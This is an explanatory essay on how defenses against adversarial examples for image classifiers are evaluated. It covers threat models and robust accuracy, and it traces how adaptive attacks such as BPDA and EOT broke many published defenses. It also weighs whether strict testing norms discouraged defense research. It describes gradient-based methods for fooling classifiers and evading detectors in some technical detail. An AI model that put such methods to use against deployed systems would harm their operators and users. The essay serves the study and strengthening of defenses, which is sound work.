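# Did Strict Evaluation Standards Discourage Research on Empirical Adversarial Defenses?

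## What does it take to test a defense against adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The classic case is a photograph with an added noise pattern that is too faint for a person to notice but changes an image classifier's answer. A defense is any change to the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to prevent this. Since about 2018, reviewers and readers have expected anyone who proposes a defense to also attack it with a method built to defeat that particular defense, and to show that the defense holds. Some researchers credit this adaptive-attack requirement with exposing a long run of false claims, while others think it made most new defenses nearly unpublishable.

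### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made changes that a person could hardly perceive to a series of ordinary photographs, and the image classifier AlexNet labeled them all "ostrich". Their test on handwritten digits shows why random testing misses the problem. 51% of the digits were still classified correctly after the researchers added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Accuracy fell to 0% with changes about one sixteenth as large that were computed to raise the error of the network under attack.

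*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the gap using a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This growth can be large because an image has thousands of values and every change raises the sum, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but they are close enough for the same attack to work. In one demonstration, a change to each value about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier.

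No one can tell whether a defense works until its author states a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a specific one, as when a malware author wants a program classified as harmless. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and every detail of the defense. This assumption comes from cryptography, where designers keep the key secret but assume the enemy knows the algorithm. A defense may also rely on a secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, provided that the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model.

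For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a single number, the perturbation bound. An image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Formally, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value and $\epsilon$ is the bound. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. Researchers chose bounds of about this size so that the image's true label stays the same.

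Nobody thinks that real attackers respect such limits. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. A precise bound also makes a claim falsifiable and protects a defense from unfair refutation. If researchers claim robustness at 8/255, an attack that needs 16/255 is worth knowing about, but it does not break the defense because it falls outside the threat model they claimed to cover.

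### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly when nobody interferes. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

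The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any allowed perturbation makes the model answer wrongly. A perturbation of zero is allowed, so an image that the model gets wrong without any change also scores 0. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on the worst case among all allowed alterations of each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and with a perturbation limit of 8/255, each can take up to 17 settings, which allows up to roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of the image. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds.

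An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail on an image. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it, but the image counts as a success for the defense in both cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it toward the true value.

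A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the model's answer on a given image. Here the doubt runs the other way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that most practical certification methods are conservative: they may fail to certify an image although no adversarial example exists near it. The share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof goes through is thus a lower bound:

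$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ \text{robust accuracy} \ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both bounds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two networks with the same architecture. They trained one by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated against the model as it trains, and the other to make its answers easy to certify. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

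| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy lies within a range less than one percentage point wide, while the first network's could be anything up to 41.99%. The "about 0%" means that the verification software could not reach a result on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so it is not evidence that the network is fragile. The adversarially trained network is very likely the more robust of the two, since AutoAttack has a good record on networks of this sort, but nobody has proved it.

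Empirical and certified defenses differ in the evidence that supports them. The evidence for an empirical defense is that the attacks tried against it failed. Cohen and colleagues write that the most one can say about a prediction by such a model is that "a specific attack was unable to find any" adversarial perturbation. A certified defense comes with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the output. This guarantee covers only particular images and a particular bound, and does not extend to new images.

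The two kinds of claim also take different evidence to refute, as Jung and Szyller (2026) explain in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate, but one example can't refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, which already allows for the model failing on 40% of images. To refute that figure, a critic needs an attack that succeeds on many more images than the attack in the original evaluation did.

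### Static and adaptive testing

An attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's robustness, so the value of a test depends on how good the attack was. Static evaluation tests a defense only against attacks that existed before it. For a classifier, that may mean running a few published algorithms with default settings. For a chatbot, it may mean replaying a fixed list of known malicious prompts, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes as a common practice. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how the defense works.

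*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates the difference with a toy cipher. Suppose a cipher encrypts messages by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the known attack moves every letter 13 places back. A designer proposes moving the letters 14 places instead. The known attack fails, so the new cipher gets a perfect score in a static evaluation. But it is no more secure than the old one, because anyone who learns of the change can move the letters back 14 places.

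In image classification, the equivalent of that fourteenth letter is often gradient masking. An attacker who knows a network's weights can use calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each color value to raise the network's error fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image by a small step along the gradient, moves any value outside the allowed bound back inside it, and repeats, often for a hundred steps or more.

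Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of a few coarse levels before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attack then has no direction to follow and stops where it began. But adversarial examples still exist, because the network itself has not improved and a somewhat larger change, still well within the bound, moves many pixels to the next level.

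An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. A rounded image looks much like the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged, and follow that gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this technique and others like it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean cases where the design of the defense necessarily causes the masking. This can happen unintentionally, since randomness, numerical instability or a very long chain of computation can spoil a gradient without the designer noticing.

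Some test results are signs of masking. If blind random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is not working properly. The same is true if the attack still fails on some images with no limit on the perturbation, since an attacker with that much freedom could replace the image with a picture of something else. But passing these checks does not show that a defense is sound. Athalye and colleagues point out that a critic needs only one attack that works, while a defender "must show no attack can succeed". Without a proof, the defender can only try hard to break the defense and report that the attempts failed.

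### The worst case for each image

A careful author therefore runs several attacks, old and new, and then has to combine the results. For example, a defended model might correctly classify 100 images when nobody attacks it. Attack A fools the model on 30 of them, and attack B on a different 30.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | wrong | correct | wrong |
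| 31–60 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 61–100 | correct | correct | correct |
| Number correct | 70 | 70 | 40 |

Each attack alone leaves 70 images correct, so the average and the lower of the two scores are both 70. But a real attacker with both attacks will try A on an image and, if that fails, try B, which leaves only 40 correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to take the worst result for each image first and then average over images. AutoAttack applies this rule automatically by running each of its four attacks only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports the same quantity as "ensemble accuracy". In practice the gap is often much smaller than in this example, because the strongest single attack comes very close to the combined figure.

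The figure of 40 is also only an upper bound, because more attacks can lower it but not raise it. If the author designs attack C specifically for this defense and it fools the model on 25 of the 40 survivors, the figure drops to 15, and further attacks may lower it again.

Published figures also differ in what they count. If the 100 images came from a test set of 125, and the model got the other 25 wrong without any attack, then clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy under A and B together is 40 out of 125, or 32%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output that the defense should prevent. Jung and Szyller, for example, compute it only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 60% here.

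### The disputed claim

The asymmetry between attacker and defender has become a grievance. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to hold up across many models, datasets and attacker adaptations. Zhang has the whole of AI security in view. For adversarial examples the complaint takes a more specific form, namely that the adaptive-attack requirement discouraged research on empirical defenses. This bundles together four assertions, which call for different evidence:

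1. Reviewers and readers enforced the requirement. Prominent researchers may recommend adaptive attacks for years while conferences go on accepting papers without them.
2. The requirement made new empirical defenses hard to publish. This is a matter of what authors submitted and what reviewers turned down, and also of work that authors abandoned after their own attacks broke it.
3. The requirement moved research toward adversarial training and certified defenses. Adversarial training is itself an empirical defense, so part of the alleged move took place inside the empirical camp. Either line of work could also have grown for reasons of its own.
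4. The move did net harm. Fewer defense papers, fewer false claims and fewer defenses that work are separate outcomes, and a fall in the number of papers could come with either of the other two, or with both.

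## How did adaptive attacks become the expected test?

The requirement took shape between 2017 and 2020, mostly through papers in which researchers attacked defenses that others had published. A small group did much of this work. Nicholas Carlini, first at Berkeley and then at Google, co-wrote the 2017, 2018 and 2020 attack papers and the 2019 guidelines.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Early attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so by 2017 several groups were trying to detect altered images and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know the detector exists, the second knows everything about it, including its weights, and the third knows how the defender trained it but has no access to the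 trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed, even against the attacker who didn't try to evade them. One detector, which used signals from the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger iterative attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

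To evade a detector, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner's usual method was to merge the two into a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", and then run an ordinary attack that aimed for one of the other classes. Under this attack, a detector that had caught 98% of adversarial digits caught none, and the alterations were only slightly larger than those that fool an unprotected network.

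Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in this dataset and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. There was no detectable difference on the color photographs of CIFAR-10.

The hardest detector to evade switches off random parts of the network, runs the same image many times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on it failed because the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A researcher who stopped there could have reported in good faith that the defense withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their formula, which produced numbers on such different scales that the search could not work. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomized network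 and searched for one alteration that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the alterations had to be about five times as large as before but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and they named randomization as the most promising direction for future work.

Carlini and Wagner ended "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) with advice they admitted might look obvious. They advised researchers to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails, report false alarms, test on more than handwritten digits and release their code. Most of the papers they examined had done none of this, and they could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors even after asking for it.

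### Nine defenses at one conference

By the next year, testing against strong iterative attacks had become standard practice, and new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so nobody could object that they had picked the weak ones. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had stated.

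| Defense | Test images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
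| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows use different datasets and perturbation bounds, so they do not rank the defenses. Defense-GAN was partially broken. Only the last two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, did not obfuscate gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them. Including the fifth row is slightly unfair because its authors said they had proposed a way to study adversarial examples, not a defense, although they had also argued that their detector was hard to evade.

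**Substituting on the backward pass.** Many defenses clean up an image with some function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. A gradient attack on the combination works in two passes. The forward pass computes the model's answer and its error $L$. The backward pass works out how that error would change with each color value of the image. As with the rounding defense described earlier, the backward pass often yields nothing useful, so the attacker ignores $g$ on that pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It has four steps:

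1. Run the real defense forward, computing $g(x)$ and then the error of $f(g(x))$.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the cleaned-up image $g(x)$, which is possible because $f$ is an ordinary network.
3. Use this as the gradient for the original image $x$, as if $g$ had left the image unchanged.
4. Move $x$ a small step in that direction, keep it within the bound, and start again.

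In symbols, for an image with true label $y$:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\ \approx\ \nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

A defense might round color values to the nearest multiple of 16, so that a pixel with value 100 reaches the network as 96. If the gradient at the rounded image indicates that a higher value would raise the error, the attacker can increase the original pixel value. The network's input stays the same until that value reaches 105, which rounds to 112. A change of 5, well within a bound of 8, then changes the network's input by 16. Not every pixel is close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work, but an image has thousands of pixels.

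When $g$ changes its input more drastically, the attacker needs a closer approximation than the unchanged input. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope, but only on the backward pass, so the forward pass still ran the real defense. Replacing the function on both passes made the attack useless against one defense and many times weaker against another.

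The inventors of thermometer encoding had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The inventors had already reported that adversarial examples made for a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did. An attacker who knows the model can do anything an outsider can, so this result meant the white-box attack was not working properly.

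**Averaging over randomness.** Other defenses change the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore looks for an alteration that works on average over the random transformations $t$, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a handful of draws gives a usable estimate:

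$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

At each step, the attacker draws $k$ fresh transformations, computes a gradient for each, and updates the image using the average gradient. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar method against the randomized detector a year earlier. Against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, averaging over 10 draws was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% once Athalye and colleagues had also fixed a numerical instability.

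Another defense resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. The strongest attack in its paper left 32.8% accuracy, and the paper dismissed an attack over many more of the possible combinations of size and padding as "computationally impossible". But an attacker does not need to cover them all, because an alteration that works for a moderate sample of combinations usually works for the rest. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

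It is not entirely clear how many of the nine papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues write that each paper argued its defense was highly robust to adaptive, white-box attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later wrote that one third of the defenses had actually been tested against such attacks. Both statements can be true, since researchers can argue that an attack would fail without running it. PixelDefend, for instance, had dismissed an attack on the whole system on the grounds that the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation.

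Athalye and colleagues concluded that every defense proposal must include an attempt at an adaptive attack, and this became the requirement. ICML, another leading conference, gave their paper its best paper award in 2018. The award came with a second talk, and Carlini devoted it entirely to advice on evaluating defenses.

### The argument from security practice

The case for the requirement starts with a principle of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: assume the enemy knows the algorithm. This rules out "security through obscurity", where a defense works only because nobody has looked at it closely, and so it rules out tests in which the attacker does not know about the defense. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even when the attacker cannot see the model's weights. They also report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making clear why they included an attacker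 who was unaware of the detector. The two only wanted to show that some defenses failed even against so weak an attacker, and they discourage other researchers from citing their paper to justify testing against one.

A claim of 60% robust accuracy within a certain bound covers every attack that stays within that bound, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Results against old attacks are therefore a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. Carlini added in 2018 that researchers had already posted more than 200 defense papers, well over half of which presented a defense that stopped existing attacks. If that were the goal, the problem would have been solved a hundred times over, and one more such defense would add nothing.

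This reasoning also applies to researchers who have no attacker in mind. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone looking for it may find it quickly. Anyone who wants to know how badly a model can fail therefore has to try hard to make it fail.

No test can establish so broad a claim, so an adaptive attack provides better evidence than a static one but not proof. How much better depends on the skill and persistence of the tester, who usually has the most to lose if the attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the held-out test data used to evaluate an ordinary model. An author who repairs the defense after a successful attack cannot reuse that attack as the final test and needs a new one designed for the repaired version.

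### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues turned this into instructions. Their guidelines, an open document that other researchers could amend, ask authors to do four main things:

- **State the claim.** Authors should give a precise threat model and report the accuracy they lose on ordinary images. If the defense can reject inputs, they should also show how many harmless ones it rejects.
- **Attack the whole defense.** They should ask which attack could possibly defeat it and then try that attack, changing the quantity that the attack optimizes where necessary. Running published attacks with their default settings does not count, because other researchers tuned those settings against other defenses.
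- **Check that the attack works.** Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful, and a larger perturbation bound should. If each color value may move by half its full range, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so accuracy better than guessing is a sign of error. An author who designs a new attack should first try it on a defense that is known to fail.
- **Release the code and the trained model.** Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as they had spent attacking them.

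Authors also have to compare their results with the corrected figures for earlier defenses. If someone claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%. Attackers, in turn, have to stay within the threat model that the defense's author stated.

The document includes a checklist, but Carlini and colleagues repeatedly warn against treating it as one and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, had not satisfied them all. They added each item because it would have exposed the flaw in some real evaluation, and they expected future evaluations to contain different mistakes. They also thought outside researchers would still need to attack defenses that had been carefully evaluated by their own authors. At the time, only one paper re-evaluated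 earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Thirteen defenses and their own adaptive attacks

The next attack paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), tested whether the advice had worked. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to substantially below what had been claimed. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate among all published defenses. But they reported on every defense they had initially selected, and the original authors confirmed the results for twelve of the thirteen.

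Tramèr and colleagues write that the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and "nearly all" by 2020. Their descriptions of the thirteen defenses suggest a slightly lower figure. Three of the papers contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, which leaves at most ten that did. One of those ten, on ensemble diversity, used only standard gradient attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues thought this defense needed no others. By either count, most of the authors had tried to break their own defenses, but their attempts were inadequate.

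One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. An ordinary network passes every positive signal to the next layer, but this defense keeps only the $k$ largest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are among the largest, so the output jumps as the image changes. The gradient at any point describes the output only up to the next jump and gives little indication of where the error rises overall.

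The remedy was to measure the general trend and ignore the jumps. A standard estimate of this kind changes the image $x$ slightly in $m$ random directions $u_i$, sees how much the error changes each time, and averages the directions, giving more weight to those that changed the error most:

$$\hat{\nabla}L(x)\ =\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the trial change. Averaging over nearby images smooths out the jumps in this deterministic defense, much as EOT smooths out a random one. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 trial changes for each estimate and took 100 steps, for a total of about two million trial changes per image. On a CIFAR-10 model that combined the defense with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defense made the model less robust.

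Most of the other attacks were simpler than the ones the defense's authors had tried.

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Original accuracy under attack | New accuracy | What the new attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removed operations that spoiled the gradient and aimed at each wrong class in turn |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger steps and more of them, then added a second attack |
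| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with rejection | 30% | 11% | Fooled only the detector for the class it aimed at, instead of all detectors |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients over the defense's random mixing of images |

The ensemble result shows how much ordinary care in running an attack matters. The original evaluation used several nearly identical attacks, each run for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. Only the last few points required a different attack, which had not existed when the defense came out.

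Other authors had made their attacks too complicated. One defense assumed that natural images keep their label under random noise and lie close to the boundary between two classes, and that no adversarial image could do both. Its authors tested it with an attack that combined four weighted components, using BPDA to approximate gradients for the two that had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead found an image that the model confidently misclassified, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point with both properties. This brought accuracy below 1%. They concluded that many authors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

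Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ideas behind the thirteen defenses they broke may still have value. One defense randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 15%, and accuracy fell no further when they removed the reconstruction step, so the trained network itself was probably somewhat robust. Mixup inference ended up with 43.9% accuracy, slightly above the 42.5% of the same model without it.

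Most authors had followed the advice and still failed, but Tramèr and colleagues reject a longer list of compulsory attacks as the remedy. They cite what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. A designer can likewise adjust a defense until every attack on a list fails. This can happen unintentionally, because an author who keeps the versions of a defense that score well on a fixed set of attacks is selecting for whatever makes those attacks fail, and masking is often the easiest way to do that. Tramèr and colleagues therefore want authors to concentrate on attacks designed by hand for the defense in question and to move results against older attacks to an appendix.

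### What the reviewers made of it

The published NeurIPS reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* give some indication of how researchers saw the requirement by 2020. None of the three reviewers disputed that authors should attack their own defenses. One questioned whether the paper was significant enough, since earlier work had already made the point, and objected that it defeated the defenses with existing techniques. For Tramèr and colleagues, the main finding was that these techniques were available but authors were not using them well.

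Another reviewer worried that authors might neglect strong adaptive attacks, intentionally or not, and asked for automated attacks that everyone could follow. The reviewer who had doubted the paper's significance also asked how many of the thirteen defenses had really needed a tailored attack, since a standard attack with better settings had broken several. The published version answers this only in part. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. The remaining reviewer, who came from computer security, thought the paper important because it exposed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences were accepting, but criticized Tramèr and colleagues for describing the attacker's access too loosely. The meta-review of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the initial reviews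 as "mixed" and recommends acceptance after several rounds of discussion.

Three reviewers of an attack paper are a small sample, and reviewers of defense papers may have thought differently. The thirteen defenses are better evidence of what conferences enforced, because each had passed review at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. By then, most defense papers accepted there included adaptive attacks, but reviewers could not reliably tell good ones from bad ones and did not always require them. As late as 2020, ICLR accepted a defense called EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks of differing numerical precision, although the paper had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. A standard attack on the average of the three networks' outputs reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

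## What does the requirement cost the author of a defense?

To meet the requirement properly, an author has to do a second research project, attacking the defense, with no clear point at which to stop. Each further attack can only lower the accuracy the author reports or leave it unchanged.

The work also takes skills that many people who develop defenses lack. In a blog post about thirteen broken defenses, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) writes that people from machine learning do not find it easy to adopt a security mindset. Specialists are much quicker. Carlini and three colleagues broke all thirteen in two months, or less than three weeks of one person's work per defense even if all four did nothing else.

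### Nothing to publish

Carlini's post also argues that an author who has spent six months on a defense has no incentive to try seriously to break it. Success would leave nothing to publish, because "people don't accept negative results". Carlini does not believe that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation. But good evaluations take time, and authors struggle to find it when nobody insists on it and the best possible outcome is a negative result.

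An author usually can't salvage the project by publishing the attack instead. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a paper about using AI to attack defenses, point out that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution. Published attack papers tend to break many defenses at once, such as ten detectors in 2017 and thirteen defenses in 2020.

An author could also narrow the claim, for example to an attacker who knows less about the model. Carlini would welcome this. But in 2020 he had the impression that reviewers rejected any defense that did not claim excellent results in every threat model, and that good papers with narrower claims never got into conferences, though he gives no count of such papers.

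He was explaining why conferences accepted so many broken defenses. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers, and too few reviewers knew how to check them, so some weak evaluations got through by luck. The complaint that the requirement discouraged research starts from the same incentive but assumes strict reviewers. An author who fears a negative result can test weakly and submit anyway when reviewers are lenient, but has to find the flaw before strict reviewers do, and may prefer to work on something else.

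### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strict testing could affect the number of papers. Suppose researchers start work on 100 defenses, 5 of which are sound, meaning that no attack within the stated threat model would break them. The researchers test their own defenses and abandon any they break. Testing never directly eliminates a sound defense, because no such attack can break it.

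With weak self-testing, authors catch 19 of the 95 unsound defenses (20%) and submit the other 76 along with the 5 sound ones. With strong self-testing, they catch 90% and submit an average of 9.5 unsound ones.

| Scenario | Sound papers | Unsound papers | Total | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-testing | 5 | 76 | 81 | 6% |
| Strong self-testing | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 34% |
| Strong, and the cost deters 2 of the 5 sound projects | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 24% |
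| Strong, and the cost deters 40% of all projects | 3 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 34% |

Between the first two rows, the number of papers falls by 82% and the field loses no sound defenses. To find each sound defense, a reader has to go through about 16 papers in the first row and about 3 in the second.

The third row adds the harm that concerns critics. Strong testing is so demanding that researchers drop 2 of the 5 sound projects. The field loses 40% of its sound defenses, but the total number of papers falls only from 14.5 to 12.5, which would be hard to notice after the earlier drop from 81. The share of sound papers is still four times what it was under weak testing.

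If the requirement deters sound and unsound projects at the same rate, as in the last row, the share of sound papers is the same as if it had deterred nobody. Someone who checked every published defense and found a third of them sound could not tell whether the requirement had deterred any sound projects.

A fall in the number of papers therefore does not prove that the requirement did harm. The harm depends on how many sound defenses researchers never developed or submitted, and the publication record contains little direct evidence of those. The calculation also treats every defense as either sound or unsound. Defenses can be partly robust, and one that fails may still contain a useful idea, so the field could lose more from abandoned projects than the table suggests.

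### Automated search for adaptive attacks

If the harm comes from the cost of testing, cheaper tests should reduce it. AutoAttack already saves authors some work, but it runs the same four attacks whatever the defense. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the tailoring as well. They observed that experts assemble adaptive attacks from a limited stock of parts: an attack algorithm with its settings, a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, and a formula for the error that the attack tries to raise. Their tool searches for a good combination in three steps:

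1. It tries approximating or removing individual parts of the network to find a version with a more useful gradient. It uses this version only to compute altered images, and then checks whether they fool the real model.
2. It tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and formula, starting with a sample of 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left.
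3. It repeats the second step on the images that withstood the first attack, until it has a sequence of three.

Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 24 defended models. For ten of them, it found attacks that lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and for the rest the two were about equally strong. With standard settings, the search took 40 minutes to 17 hours per model on a single graphics card, an amount of computing that most authors had available.

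The tool did not settle how long an evaluation should run. One of its targets combined adversarial training with a version of k-Winners-Take-All, the defense that masks gradients on purpose. With the standard limit of 3 seconds per image for each attack, the model kept 63.56% accuracy at a bound of 4/255, only slightly below the 64.91% it kept under AutoAttack. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%.

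The search can also miss attacks that a person would think of, because it only combines techniques already added to it. It left 3.07% accuracy on a defense whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% by hand. But it sometimes found stronger attacks than a defense's own authors had. On a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, the authors' tailored attacks had left 31.6% accuracy, while a sequence of eight automatically chosen attacks left 26.87%.

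On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the search changed AutoAttack's result by less than 0.1 percentage points. Yao and colleagues give two explanations. Their set of techniques may be too limited, and these models refine a known training procedure, whereas a new kind of defense typically needs a new attack. Carlini and colleagues similarly included only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training in *AutoAdvExBench*, because the differences between them don't matter to an attacker.

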